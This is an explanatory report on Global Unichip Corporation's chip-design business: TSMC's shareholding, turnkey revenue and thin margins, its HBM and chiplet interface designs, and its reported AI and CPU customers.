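# Global Unichip Corporation's work on AI and high-performance computing chips

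## What does GUC do, and how did AI chips become its main source of growth?

Global Unichip Corporation (GUC) is a Taiwanese company that turns other firms' chip designs into manufactured chips. It was founded in 1998, has its head office in Hsinchu and employs 791 people, according to Google Finance's *Global Unichip Corp*. Its shares trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange. GUC owns no chip factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes all of its chips, according to TSMC's company profile *Global UniChip Corp*. Since 2025 GUC has grown very fast, mostly on chips for data centres, a category in which it reports AI processors together with other kinds of chip.

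TSMC is also GUC's largest shareholder, with 46,687,859 of the company's 134,011,911 shares, or 34.8%, according to GUC's *Year 2026 Annual General Shareholders' Meeting Resolution* (2026). At that meeting, on May 21, 2026, shareholders elected nine directors for three-year terms. Four represent TSMC: Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief; L.C. Lu, a TSMC vice president for research and development; Sean Tai, GUC's president; and Lie-Szu Juang, GUC's vice chairman. The other five are independent directors who own no GUC shares, though one, Kenneth Kin, used to be TSMC's senior vice president for sales.

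GUC's voting rules help a large minority shareholder elect directors. Under its articles of incorporation, each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and a shareholder may cast all of them for one candidate. With nine seats open, TSMC had about 420 million votes. Its four representatives received about 380 million in total, so TSMC could have elected all four on its own. It still lacks a majority on the board, which chooses the chair and decides by a majority of the directors present.

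### From specification to finished chip

GUC's business is application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one customer or one kind of task. A general-purpose processor has to run any program, so it includes circuits that a given job may never use. An ASIC can leave those out and save energy, but it is expensive to design, pays off only if many are made, and is hard to adapt if the task changes.

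A die is a single piece of silicon carrying a circuit. The factory prints many copies of the circuit on a round silicon wafer, then cuts it into dies. One finished package may hold several dies.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor. A processor running an AI model has to fetch enormous amounts of data, and HBM gives that data a far wider path than ordinary memory modules elsewhere on the circuit board do.

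CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate") is TSMC's method of mounting processor dies and HBM stacks side by side in one package. They sit on an interposer, a thin layer that connects them with much finer wiring than a circuit board can carry.

To order an AI accelerator, a processor for the arithmetic of AI models, a customer such as a cloud company first decides which calculations the chip must do, how fast, and with how much memory and power. How much of the design GUC then does depends on the customer's own chip team. Some customers give GUC only this specification, an arrangement the industry calls "spec-in", and GUC works out the architecture and the logic. Others write the logic themselves and come to GUC for the later stages. GUC's engineers then combine the customer's circuits with ready-made ones, called IP blocks, such as Arm processor cores and GUC's own circuits for connecting a processor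 to HBM.

Before the next step, physical design, the chip is a description of what the circuits do, written in something like program code. GUC turns that description into a drawing of the silicon. Its engineers decide where every group of transistors goes, route the wires between them, and check that signals arrive on time and that the chip stays within its power limits. A larger die costs more and a faster one usually draws more power, so much of the work is balancing size, speed, cost and power. The engineers also add circuits solely to help factory equipment find defective chips.

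GUC then sends the finished drawing to TSMC, a step called tape-out. There is no working chip yet, because TSMC still has to make the masks that carry the pattern and run the first wafers, and engineers have to measure the dies that come back. This can take a long time. GUC taped out one of its memory interfaces in the first quarter of 2025 and counted it as proven on silicon a year later.

If the samples work, TSMC manufactures wafers in volume. For an accelerator with HBM, it also assembles the dies on the interposer. GUC designs that interposer and the package around it, and simulates their electrical signals, heat and mechanical strain. The services listed on TSMC's page also include test engineering, trials of the chip in a complete system, reliability work and supply chain management. The customer receives finished chips, installs them in its servers and supplies the software.

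A customer doesn't have to buy all of this. In its 2025 business report, GUC describes its role in AI accelerators as support in CoWoS and physical design, so the customer may well have conceived such a chip and written its logic without GUC.

### Design fees and chip sales

GUC charges customers non-recurring engineering (NRE) fees for design work, once per design, regardless of how many chips they later order. It also offers a turnkey production service, in which it orders the wafers, packaging and testing and sells the finished chips to the customer. GUC licenses IP blocks to other chip designers as well, and counts that income together with NRE in its recent monthly reports.

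Turnkey revenue is the full price of the chips, including what GUC paid TSMC and other suppliers to make them. If a chip costs GUC NT$80 and sells for NT$100, GUC records NT$100 of revenue and keeps NT$20 for its own expenses and profit. Two companies could do the same engineering on the same chip and report very different revenue if one sold the finished chips and the other left the customer to buy them directly from TSMC.

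In 2025 GUC's audited revenue consisted of NT$25.7 billion from goods, roughly three-quarters of the total, and NT$8.4 billion from NRE. Production's share had been growing. In November 2024, a slow month, GUC (2024) reported 66% of sales from turnkey and 34% from NRE. By October 2026 turnkey had reached 82%.

GUC collects design fees first and earns revenue from chip sales later, if the chip reaches production. It told shareholders that it grew in 2025 because AI-related design projects from earlier years had entered verification and mass production.

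### The move to data-centre chips

GUC's revenue changed little from 2022 to 2024. Stockopedia's *3443 — Global Unichip Income Statement* gives NT$24.0 billion for 2022, NT$26.2 billion for 2023 and NT$25.0 billion for 2024. In 2025 revenue rose 36% to NT$34.1 billion, about US$1.1 billion. About 70% of that increase came in the fourth quarter, for which GUC (2026) reported revenue of NT$12.4 billion, more than double the figure for the same quarter of 2024.

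GUC's revenue from cloud products grew 83% in 2025, while revenue from consumer electronics fell 12%, a decline GUC attributed to uncertainty over tariffs. Revenue from automotive chips grew 225%, but they still made up less than 4% of sales in the first nine months of 2026.

Growth then sped up. In its October 2026 sales report, the latest available, GUC (2026) reported revenue of NT$52.5 billion for the first ten months of the year. This was 106% more than in the same months of 2025 and about 50% more than in all of 2025. October revenue was NT$8.4 billion. These monthly figures are unaudited.

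GUC's revenue in the latest reported quarter, which ended in September, was NT$18.75 billion, up 118% from a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Global Unichip Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026), a machine-generated digest of GUC's filings. The summary's nine-month total exactly matches GUC's own monthly reports. Cloud products made up 83% of sales over those nine months, or NT$36.4 billion. (The 83% given earlier for 2025 is a growth rate, not a share of sales.) Edge AI, chips that run AI models in devices outside data centres, made up just under 10% of sales.

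The sharpest change in the same digest is in its breakdown of wafer products by manufacturing generation. Revenue from chips made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, rose from NT$3.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to NT$22.6 billion a year later. That increase of about NT$19 billion equals some 86% of the growth in GUC's total revenue over the period, so older products have contributed little to the boom.

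It is harder to tell how much of this is AI, because GUC's 2025 report describes its cloud group as products "such as AI servers, high-performance computing chips, and cryptocurrencies". The cryptocurrency chips are used to mine digital currencies such as Bitcoin, not for AI, and they have mattered to GUC's results before. The list of past quarters in Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q3 2025 earnings summary* attributes growth in late 2024 partly to cryptocurrency chips, and growth in the quarter before that partly to AI and machine learning. The AI chips in the cloud group may therefore have grown faster or slower than the group's 83% in 2025.

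Server processors also make it hard to tell how much of GUC's growth comes from AI accelerators. When GUC announced record revenue of NT$5.84 billion for August 2026, the Taiwanese reporter 卓 (2026), in *ASIC專案再放量！創意8月營收再飆新高*, attributed it to growing shipments of AI ASICs. 三立新聞網's *ASIC大廠前8月合併營收飆逾百億 目標價調升！最大股東是台積電* (2026) gave the same reason but also cited an analysis by the investment adviser 統一投顧, which pointed to strong CPU orders from a cloud company. A CPU is the general-purpose processor that works alongside the accelerators in an AI server and also runs ordinary cloud software. AI may drive much of the demand for CPUs, but selling more of them does not increase the world's supply of accelerators.

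### Why profit grew more slowly than revenue

GUC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, fell from 32.4% in 2024 to 24.8% in 2025. Its audited accounts show that revenue rose 36%, from NT$25.0 billion to NT$34.1 billion, while the cost of revenue rose from NT$16.9 billion to NT$25.7 billion. GUC therefore kept less than NT$4 of each additional NT$100 in revenue after direct costs, and its gross profit grew only about 4%, from about NT$8.1 billion to NT$8.5 billion.

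GUC attributes the lower margin to a larger share of turnkey work. As a hypothetical example, a company that charges NT$100 for design work costing it NT$50 has a gross margin of 50%. If it also sells NT$300 of chips that it pays suppliers NT$255 to make, its gross profit rises from NT$50 to NT$95, but its margin falls to 24% because most of the new revenue goes to suppliers. GUC's own gross profit grew far less than in this example.

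Operating profit did better than gross profit in 2025, rising 14% to NT$4.3 billion, but more than half of the increase came from reversing an earlier accounting charge. GUC had set aside NT$146 million in 2024 for customers who might not pay, and it took the same amount back into profit in 2025.

The 2026 results make the turnkey explanation look incomplete. The first-quarter figures come from Quartr's *Global Unichip (3443) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026), and the second-quarter margin comes from its *Global Unichip (3443) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The turnkey share for 2025 is the share of goods in audited revenue.

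| Period | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Turnkey share | Gross profit (NT$ billion) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | 34.1 | 75% | 8.5 | 24.8% |
| First quarter 2026 | 11.4 | 86% | 3.1 | 27.2% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 13.9 | 83% | 3.0 | 21.5% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 18.8 | 89% | 3.9 | 20.6% |

In the first quarter of 2026, turnkey's share was well above its 2025 level, and the margin was also higher. In the second quarter, turnkey's share slipped and the margin fell by almost six points. The margin evidently depends on the terms of individual chips and design jobs as well as the mix between them.

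GUC's gross profit barely changed in 2025 but grew in 2026, as high sales volume made up for thin margins. In the first nine months of 2026 the company earned NT$10.0 billion of gross profit, more than in all of 2025, and its net profit rose 110%, slightly faster than revenue.

Selling chips also ties up cash, since GUC has to pay for wafers before it can deliver the chips. During 2025 its inventories grew from NT$2.8 billion to NT$10.1 billion, and its operations consumed NT$1.1 billion of cash, after generating NT$6.2 billion in 2024. Advance payments from customers cover part of the cost. Deloitte, GUC's auditor, chose sales of goods to specific customers for closer checking because those customers may change their orders as demand shifts.

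In October 2026, GUC made a net profit of about NT$500 million, or NT$3.73 a share, on record revenue, according to 三立新聞網's *大盤拖累！台積電「親兒子」連2根跌停 失守7000元大關* (2026). That profit was 6% of sales, compared with 12% over the preceding nine months. A few large deliveries at low margins could be enough to cause such a drop.

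## How do GUC's designs connect processors to memory and to each other?

Most of the IP blocks that GUC advertises for AI chips link a processor to its HBM or one processor die to another. These links matter because an accelerator's arithmetic circuits sit idle whenever data arrives too slowly.

NVIDIA explains that an accelerator generating text with a language model has to keep reading the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and stored results from earlier in the conversation. If a hypothetical accelerator must read 100 gigabytes of weights for every step, memory that delivers 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) needs 33 milliseconds to supply them. The chip then can't take more than about 30 steps a second, however fast its arithmetic is. It can read the weights once for many users, but each user adds stored results that it also has to read.

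An HBM stack reaches high speeds by exchanging data over a thousand or more wires at once. Placing the stack beside the processor keeps those wires short, so they take less energy to drive.

### What the controller and PHY do

GUC designs both parts of the circuitry that connects a processor to HBM, the controller and the PHY (short for "physical layer"). The controller determines what to fetch and when, and the PHY sends and receives the electrical signals.

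A read begins when a processor core requests the data at an address. The controller identifies which part of which memory die holds the data. The memory must open a row of cells before reading from it, which takes time. The controller therefore reorders waiting requests so that several can use the same open row, and it keeps other parts of the stack busy in the meantime. It also schedules regular refreshes because the cells slowly lose their charge.

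The PHY turns the controller's commands into precisely timed voltages and drives them across the interposer to the base die, the bottom layer of the HBM stack. Vertical connections then carry the signals up to the right memory die. When the data comes back, the PHY samples each wire when its voltage is easiest to read and passes the bits to the controller, which checks them for errors and returns them to the core.

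The better the controller orders requests, the more of the memory's theoretical speed the processor gets. When announcing its HBM4 design, GUC (2025) claimed that data occupies the connection about 90% of the time even when reads and writes are random.

### Why the interposer limits speed

TSMC offers three kinds of CoWoS, each with a different interposer. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon, which can carry the finest wires but is expensive and hard to make very large. CoWoS-R uses copper wires in layers of organic material, a kind of plastic. CoWoS-L embeds small silicon bridges in an organic layer wherever two dies need especially dense wiring.

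At 16 billion bits per second (Gbps), each bit lasts 62.5 trillionths of a second. The interposer's wires are very thin, so their resistance weakens and blurs the signal, and they run so close together that a change on one disturbs its neighbours. Thousands of circuits switching together also make the supply voltage fluctuate. If a bit blurs into the next one, the receiver can't distinguish a one from a zero, and the designer has to slow the link down or improve the wiring.

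For its HBM3E design, GUC (2024) added capacitors to steady the supply voltage, using different types for CoWoS-S and CoWoS-R. It also patented a layout with angled wires, so that a memory stack doesn't have to line up exactly with its PHY. On a test chip with Micron's HBM3E memory, GUC measured 9.2 Gbps per wire on both kinds of interposer, across a range of temperatures and voltages.

### How fast are GUC's memory interfaces, and which ones work?

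The peak bandwidth of one HBM stack is the number of data pins times the rate per pin, divided by eight to turn bits into bytes. HBM3E has 1,024 data pins, so at 9.2 Gbps per pin it delivers 1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8 = 1,178 GB/s, or about 1.18 TB/s. HBM4 has twice as many data pins.

| GUC design | Data pins | Rate per pin | Peak bandwidth per stack | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3, 5 nm | 1,024 | 8.4 Gbps | 1.08 TB/s | Silicon-proven in 2023 |
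| HBM3E, 3 nm | 1,024 | 9.2 Gbps | 1.18 TB/s | In customers' products |
| HBM4, 3 nm | 2,048 | 12 Gbps | 3.07 TB/s | Silicon-proven in early 2026 |
| HBM4E, 2 nm | 2,048 | 16 Gbps | 4.10 TB/s | Taped out; adopted in customers' designs |

"Silicon-proven" means that engineers have tested a manufactured chip and confirmed that it works. The HBM3 entry comes from GUC's announcement of that result. The HBM4E figure agrees with what memory makers are preparing. SK Hynix showed an HBM4E stack rated at 4 TB/s in June 2026 (Mujtaba, 2026, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*).

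In its April 2025 announcement, GUC claimed that its HBM4 PHY had 2.5 times the bandwidth of HBM3, but that ratio fits HBM3E instead. Dividing the PHY's 3.07 TB/s by 2.5 gives 1.23 TB/s, which 1,024 pins deliver at 9.6 Gbps, an HBM3E speed. GUC's own 8.4 Gbps HBM3 design would give a ratio of almost 2.9. A year later, GUC (2026) repeated the 2.5 figure with HBM3E as the baseline, so the 2025 announcement probably used "HBM3" loosely to mean HBM3E.

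GUC also claims 1.5 times the power efficiency for HBM4. If that means data moved per unit of energy, an interface with 2.5 times the bandwidth still draws about two-thirds more power at full speed.

HBM3E is the newest of these designs that GUC reports in finished products. In September 2024, GUC announced that a leading cloud provider and several makers of high-performance computing chips had adopted the 3-nanometre version. By April 2026 the design was in customers' 3-nanometre products and, according to GUC, had run 15% above its specified speed in production.

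GUC taped out its HBM4 test chip in the first quarter of 2025. In April 2026, at a TSMC event in North America, it demonstrated the chip running at 12 Gbps with HBM4 memory from an unnamed partner.

The performance of GUC's HBM4E design is less certain. In September 2026 GUC announced that it had taped out the PHY on TSMC's 2-nanometre process with CoWoS-L, and that customers had adopted the PHY and controller in their AI ASICs. The 16 Gbps figure in that announcement comes from timing sign-off, in which GUC's engineers calculated that signals would arrive on time under every operating condition they checked. GUC gave no measurements from a manufactured chip. If HBM4E takes as long to prove as HBM4 did, measured results will come in 2027. Memory manufacturers were still sending out HBM4E samples that month, and TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth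 and lower power use* put the memory's launch in 2027.

### Rival memory interfaces

GUC's customers can buy similar circuits elsewhere. Rambus, an American company, sells HBM controllers that chip designers combine with another supplier's PHY. Synopsys, one of the largest suppliers of chip-design software and IP blocks, has its own HBM4 test chip. According to Synopsys' *World's First HBM4 IP Test Chip*, the chip ran at 9.2 Gbps, the fastest speed the attached memory supported, and is designed for up to 12 Gbps. GUC's demonstration was faster, but the gap may come from the memory samples rather than the interface circuits.

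Nvidia has gone further with NVHBM, which it announced in August 2026, by moving the controller from the processor to the base die of the memory stack. A narrower custom PHY connects the processor to the base die. Nvidia claims up to 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E, which has yet to launch, and 15% lower memory power. It also claims that the PHY and its supporting circuits take up to 67% less area, which leaves more of the processor die for computing.

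In *NVHBM is not a memory revolution*, an analysis for the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES, Weng (2026) describes NVHBM as an extension of existing custom HBM and argues that Nvidia is trying to define how other companies' AI chips connect to memory. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Marvell, another designer of custom chips, has also shown a way to move interface circuits off the accelerator.

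An accelerator built around NVHBM does not need a standard HBM controller and PHY of the kind GUC sells. The threat to GUC's sales is limited for now because Nvidia offers NVHBM only through NVLink Fusion, its programme for connecting other companies' chips to its own server systems. Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, is the first partner.

### Links between dies that sit side by side

Chipmaking equipment can print a pattern of only about 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, so designers must divide a larger processor among several dies, often called chiplets. The links between these dies must be fast enough for the package to work as one chip.

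GUC first developed its own links, called GLink. GUC (2021) says the second generation passed full tests on 5-nanometre silicon in August 2021. Seven months later, ten companies, including TSMC, Intel, AMD, Google Cloud, Meta and Microsoft, founded a consortium for an open standard called Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), according to *UCIe 4.0 brings memory into chiplets* (Peddie, 2026). A common standard makes it easier to combine dies from different companies, and GUC now sells UCIe designs as well as GLink.

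A UCIe link has a PHY on each die, with data lanes running between them across the interposer. Inside each die, GUC adds a bridge that translates between the link and the die's internal data network. The bridge also holds data back when the receiving die is busy. Lanes can deteriorate in use, so GUC builds in monitoring circuits from proteanTecs, which check every lane while data is flowing. If a lane weakens, the link switches to a spare.

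Links to other dies and links to HBM share the limited space along the edge of a die, so designers compare links by how many trillion bits per second (Tbps) they carry per millimetre of edge. GUC's headline figures count traffic in both directions, so one die can send data to another at half the stated rate.

| GUC link | Both directions, per mm | Each way, per mm | Each way over 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
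| GLink 2.3LL | 5 Tbps | 2.5 Tbps | 25 Tbps (3.1 TB/s) |
| UCIe, 32 Gbps per lane | 10 Tbps | 5 Tbps | 50 Tbps (6.25 TB/s) |
| UCIe, 64 Gbps per lane | 21 Tbps | 10.5 Tbps | 105 Tbps (13.1 TB/s) |

Ten millimetres of die edge using the fastest link could carry the peak output of about four HBM4 stacks in each direction. Both UCIe designs work out at a little over 300 lanes per millimetre, so nearly all of the improvement in bandwidth comes from running each lane faster.

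The GLink figures come from HPCwire's *GUC Taped Out 3nm 8.6Gbps HBM3 and 5Tbps/mm GLink-2.5D IP*. It also gives an end-to-end delay of 5 billionths of a second and energy use of 0.27 trillionths of a joule per bit, so sending 1 TB/s takes a little over 2 watts. GUC had already validated this link on 5-nanometre silicon when it taped out the 3-nanometre version.

GUC took much longer to prove its 32 Gbps UCIe design than its HBM4 interface. It announced the UCIe design's tape-out on TSMC's 3-nanometre process in January 2024. In spring 2025 it reported that the first silicon ran reliably at 32 Gbps, but its engineers had not finished testing it across all operating conditions. According to its 2025 business report, GUC validated its first 3-nanometre UCIe silicon, apparently this design, in the third quarter of 2025, nearly two years after a November 2023 tape-out.

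GUC taped out the 64 Gbps version in December 2025 and expects to prove it on silicon in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, 21 Tbps per millimetre is a design figure. GUC (2026) called 64 Gbps the highest speed in the UCIe standard when it announced the tape-out. It had made the same claim for 32 Gbps in early 2025, before the UCIe Consortium (2025) added 48 and 64 Gbps in version 3.0 that August.

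The newer claim appears to still hold under version 4.0, which the consortium released on November 12, 2026. Peddie describes improvements at 48 and 64 Gbps but no faster rate. One improvement is an optional low-power mode. The consortium says it cuts a link's power by 30% to 80% at 64 Gbps if the dies are less than about 5 millimetres apart and use similar manufacturing processes. GUC's 64 Gbps design supports version 3.0, and GUC hasn't announced a design with the new mode.

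Version 4.0 also allows the memory controller to sit on a separate die, connected to the processor by a UCIe link. Like NVHBM, this would move the HBM controller off the processor, but it would use an open standard. It could suit GUC better than NVHBM because the processor would still need the kind of link that GUC sells.

### Links between stacked dies

Two dies can also be stacked one on top of the other. TSMC's stacking method is called SoIC, and GUC's link for stacked dies is GLink-3D. A stacked link can use the whole area where the dies meet instead of just an edge, and the distance between them is almost zero. *Updates on UCIe Technology* (Das Sharma, 2024) gives a top speed of 4 Gbps per connection for the stacked version of UCIe, against 32 Gbps at the time for dies side by side. The slower signals need simpler circuits, and the number of connections more than makes up for the lower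 speed. With connections 10 micrometres apart, one square millimetre holds 10,000 of them. If all carried data at 4 Gbps, the total would be 40 Tbps.

GUC's main argument for stacking is cost. AI chips contain a lot of SRAM, the fast memory built into the processor. Newer manufacturing processes shrink logic circuits considerably but SRAM much less, so making both on the newest process means paying a high price for memory that barely benefits. GUC (2024) recommends making the SRAM on an older, cheaper process and stacking a die of newer logic on top.

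In the face-to-face form of SoIC, the circuits of the two dies face each other, which keeps the links between them very short. The bottom die's circuits are therefore on the side of its silicon away from the package. Its signals to HBM and neighbouring dies, and the power for both dies, have to pass through the silicon in vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs).

GUC makes "face-up" versions of its HBM and UCIe PHYs for the bottom die of a stack, because an ordinary PHY sends its signals out of the side that would face the die above. The face-up HBM4 PHY contains TSVs for its own signals, power and ground, and others reserved for carrying power to the die above. GUC also offers a face-up HBM4E PHY. In July 2025, GUC (2025) announced the tape-out of a face-up UCIe design on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, with a signed-off speed of 36 Gbps per lane. Earlier that year, it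 had described the planned design as a version of its 40 Gbps link.

GUC reported in April 2024 that GLink-3D had passed silicon tests at 9 Tbps per square millimetre on a test chip that stacked 5-nanometre processor logic on 6-nanometre SRAM. A first customer's product, which also stacked logic on memory, had passed too. Stacking makes it harder to remove heat and distribute power, and GUC offers to simulate both as part of its service.

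GLink-3D 2.0 is much denser than the previous generation. GUC (2025) gives its bandwidth as 50 Tbps per square millimetre, and 40 Tbps for a version customised for a lead customer, whose chip stacks a 3-nanometre die on a 5-nanometre one. According to GUC's business report, the 3-nanometre design for this kind of stack taped out in June 2025 and the 5-nanometre design in July. GUC announced that the customised link had "achieved" 40 Tbps only two months after the second tape-out. That left very little time to manufacture, stack and test the dies, so the figure probably describes the design rather than a measurement.

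## Which AI and data-centre chips has GUC worked on?

GUC has described several customers without naming them, including the one for its 3-on-5-nanometre stacked chip. VSORA, a French AI chip designer, has publicly confirmed GUC's work on its Jotunn8 processor. Press reports linking GUC to Google, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla cite unnamed sources, and those about Google and Meta mostly concern CPUs, not AI accelerators.

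| Chip | GUC's part | Process and packaging | Latest status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSORA's Jotunn8 accelerator | Physical design through to finished chips | 5 nm, CoWoS-S | Exhibited in May 2026 | GUC and VSORA |
| Cloud provider's chip with HBM3E | HBM3E controller and PHY | 3 nm; packaging not given | Tape-out due in 2024 | GUC; customer unnamed |
| AI accelerators | Physical design and CoWoS | Process not given; CoWoS | Not given chip by chip | GUC; customers unnamed |
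| Stacked chip | Custom GLink-3D links | 3 nm on 5 nm, SoIC | Taped out in mid-2025 | GUC; customer unnamed |
| AI ASICs with HBM4E | HBM4E controller and PHY | 2 nm, CoWoS-L | In design, September 2026 | GUC; customers unnamed |
| Google's Axion CPUs | Design support | 3 nm; packaging not given | New versions competing for 2027 capacity | Press |
| Meta's next CPU | Not given | Not given | Project won by March 2026 | Press |
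| Microsoft chips, type unknown | Not given | 3 nm; packaging not given | Volume production expected | Press |
| Tesla's AI5 | Design and access to TSMC | 3 nm, ordinary organic substrate | Volume production in 2027 or later | Press |

### Jotunn8

Jotunn8 is VSORA's accelerator for inference, which means running a trained AI model. GUC exhibited it at a TSMC event in Europe in May 2026 (GUC, 2026). GUC took over the design at the netlist, a list of the chip's logic circuits and the connections between them, and managed everything from there to manufacturing. VSORA therefore handled the architecture and the logic.

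The processor consists of several dies made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process. They exchange data over GLink at 17.2 Gbps per lane. GUC also supplied the controller and PHY for the HBM3E memory. The interposer covers about 2,570 square millimetres, roughly a square with 5-centimetre sides, which is three times the largest area a chipmaking machine can print at once.

GUC's announcement gave no computing speed, memory capacity or date for volume production. VSORA's chief executive, Khaled Maalej, credited GUC with helping to turn the architecture into silicon, so working samples probably exist. GUC mentioned only a "reliable path to production", which suggests that volume manufacturing had not begun. Jotunn8 can't account for much of GUC's recent growth, because most of it came from 3-nanometre chips.

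### Customers that GUC has not named

The cloud provider that adopted GUC's 3-nanometre HBM3E design in 2024 is still anonymous. The headline of TrendForce's *GUC Announces HBM3E IP Adoption by Multiple CSPs* (2024) refers to several cloud providers, but GUC mentioned only one in its statement. GUC expected the chip to tape out that year.

The chip is probably an accelerator, since most server CPUs use ordinary memory modules instead of HBM. GUC's confirmed role is small, because the customer's engineers or another company may have done the rest of the physical design.

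GUC's 2025 business report describes a larger role, covering physical design and CoWoS work on customers' AI accelerators. The description directly follows a passage praising Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the accelerator Google uses to train and run its own models. GUC says it has "also benefited from this wave", but doesn't say that Google is one of the accelerator customers. The phrase could equally mean that the TPU's success has encouraged other companies to order their own chips.

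### The Google and Meta CPUs

An AI server needs a CPU to supply its accelerators with work. When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the CPU receives it over the network, converts the text into numbers and groups it with other users' requests. It then sends the batch to the accelerators, which run the model. The CPU converts their output back into text and sends it to the user. If the model needs to search a database or run a program, a CPU usually does that too. DIGITIMES's *News tagged GUC* (2026) includes an April report linking a surge in CPU demand to AI agents, which constantly run such searches and programs.

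Google's Axion server CPUs use processor designs from the British company Arm. Reports of GUC's role date back at least to October 2025, when the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times wrote that GUC was helping to design Axion on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. TrendForce's *Google’s First Arm-Based CPU Axion Reportedly Built on TSMC 3nm* (2025) repeated the claim in English. TrendForce is a Taiwanese market research firm whose news desk often summarises Commercial Times, so the two reports count as one source.

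In March 2026, Commercial Times also reported, again citing unnamed sources, that GUC had won next-generation CPU projects from Google and Meta. TrendForce's *CSPs Accelerate ASIC Push in 2H26, Challenging NVIDIA* (2026) gives no process, packaging or schedule for either chip.

GUC's results fit the reports that it worked on Google's Axion chip. Commercial Times predicted in October 2025 that the chip would lift GUC's business the following year, and GUC's 3-nanometre revenue then rose almost sevenfold in the first nine months of 2026. An investment adviser separately attributed GUC's strong sales to CPU orders from a cloud company. None of this identifies Google as the customer, but a very large 3-nanometre product did enter production at about the predicted time.

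The Taiwanese financial news site Anue has reported that GUC's 3- and 5-nanometre design services for Google cover TPUs as well as Axion. The claim appears in TrendForce's *Meta Reportedly Weighs Google TPU Deployment in 2027, Boosting Broadcom, Taiwan’s GUC*, which also names Broadcom as Google's partner on the TPU. Both claims could be right, because a large chip can involve several design companies. But the Commercial Times reports from October 2025 and March 2026 connect GUC only with Google's CPUs, so the TPU claim is much weaker than the Axion one.

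CPU work may protect GUC from some competition. TrendForce's *Alchip Says Key Customer’s AI Chip Enters Mass Production in May* reports that Johnny Shen, chairman of the rival design company Alchip, said in May 2026 that the custom CPU market is harder to enter than the custom accelerator market. Arm became a newer threat in March 2026, when it unveiled its first complete data-centre CPU, and DIGITIMES reported that GUC would be affected. A cloud company that buys Arm's finished chip doesn't need to pay GUC to develop a similar one.

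### Microsoft and Tesla

The recent reports about Microsoft come from two sources. On November 14, 2026, 三立新聞網's *Google擴大第8代TPU 「這2大廠」迎接大單！目標價曝光* (2026) reported that a Taiwanese investment adviser expected Microsoft and Google projects entering volume production to raise GUC's earnings to NT$225 a share in 2027, which would be eight times the 2025 figure. Two weeks later, Commercial Times wrote that GUC would give Microsoft's in-house chips and Google's Axion 2 and Axion 3 priority in its limited 3-nanometre capacity. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC*, attributes that report to the newspaper's supply-chain sources.

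Neither account identifies the Microsoft chip. Microsoft designs both CPUs and accelerators. Its Maia 200 accelerator uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, but so do many chips that GUC did not work on.

In July 2026, Jin (2026), in *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC*, named GUC as Tesla's design partner for the TSMC version of AI5, Tesla's next AI processor, citing the Chinese technology news site ITHome. Commercial Times made the same claim in November, and neither Tesla nor GUC responded to it, according to *特斯拉AI5芯片难在明年量产？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

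Tesla is having both TSMC and Samsung make AI5. Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*, put the TSMC tape-out several months before Samsung's. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has shown a sample, which Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor* describes as having 12 memory packages, apparently standard products, on an organic substrate. A chip built this way needs neither an HBM interface nor CoWoS, so GUC's contribution would be physical design and a place in TSMC's queue.

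AI5 may add little to data-centre computing. Musk said in April 2026 that Tesla would use it first in its Optimus robots and its own AI training clusters, and in November he again put Optimus ahead of cars. Sources also disagree about when volume production will start. In July, TechNews 科技新報's *AI 晶片應用擴大，台積電 3 奈米版圖再延伸* (2026) forecast mid-2027, which is also Musk's target. 财联社 now considers any volume production in 2027 unlikely because GUC is favouring its cloud customers, whose orders are steadier and more profitable. Faisal interprets the supply-chain reports as delaying only large-scale use in cars, until 2028.

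### Why cloud companies buy only part of the design work

Large American cloud companies tend to write a chip's logic themselves and pay a specialist for physical design and packaging. Industry sources quoted by Commercial Times attribute this to high labour costs in the United States. TrendForce's *CSPs’ ASIC Push Sparks Competition Among IC Designers, Margins Under Pressure* adds that close ties to TSMC give Taiwanese design companies an advantage in the later stages.

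Companies have reasons besides wages to keep the early work in-house. The logic depends on which models a company runs and how its software divides up the calculations, which the company knows better than any supplier could. Owning the logic also makes it easier to change suppliers for the next chip. Physical design varies less between customers. It needs many engineers for a limited time, and a supplier that has already taken several chips through the same TSMC process knows where problems tend to occur. GUC can also provide memory and die-to-die links that it has already tested.

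This arrangement may not last. The same industry sources expect cloud companies to gradually build up their own physical design teams. They also report falling margins as companies that used to sell only standard chips, such as MediaTek, compete for custom work.

### Broadcom, MediaTek and Alchip

GUC's main competitors have stronger links to the best-known cloud accelerators. Broadcom, an American chip company, is Google's partner on the TPU v7p (Ironwood). TrendForce states this as fact, without attributing it to unnamed sources.

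MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for smartphone chips, has confirmed that it is developing AI ASICs, but as of March 2026 it had not named its customers. In spring 2026 it doubled its forecast for that year's AI ASIC revenue to US$2 billion and said a second project should reach mass production by the end of 2027. The customer is widely assumed to be Google, and the chips the TPU v7e and v8e. In June, Liu (2026), in *MediaTek, Google reportedly deepen ASIC ties as SerDes race hits 448G*, still described the partnership as reported rather than confirmed, but by August DIGITIMES was saying that MediaTek had won a Google TPU deal.

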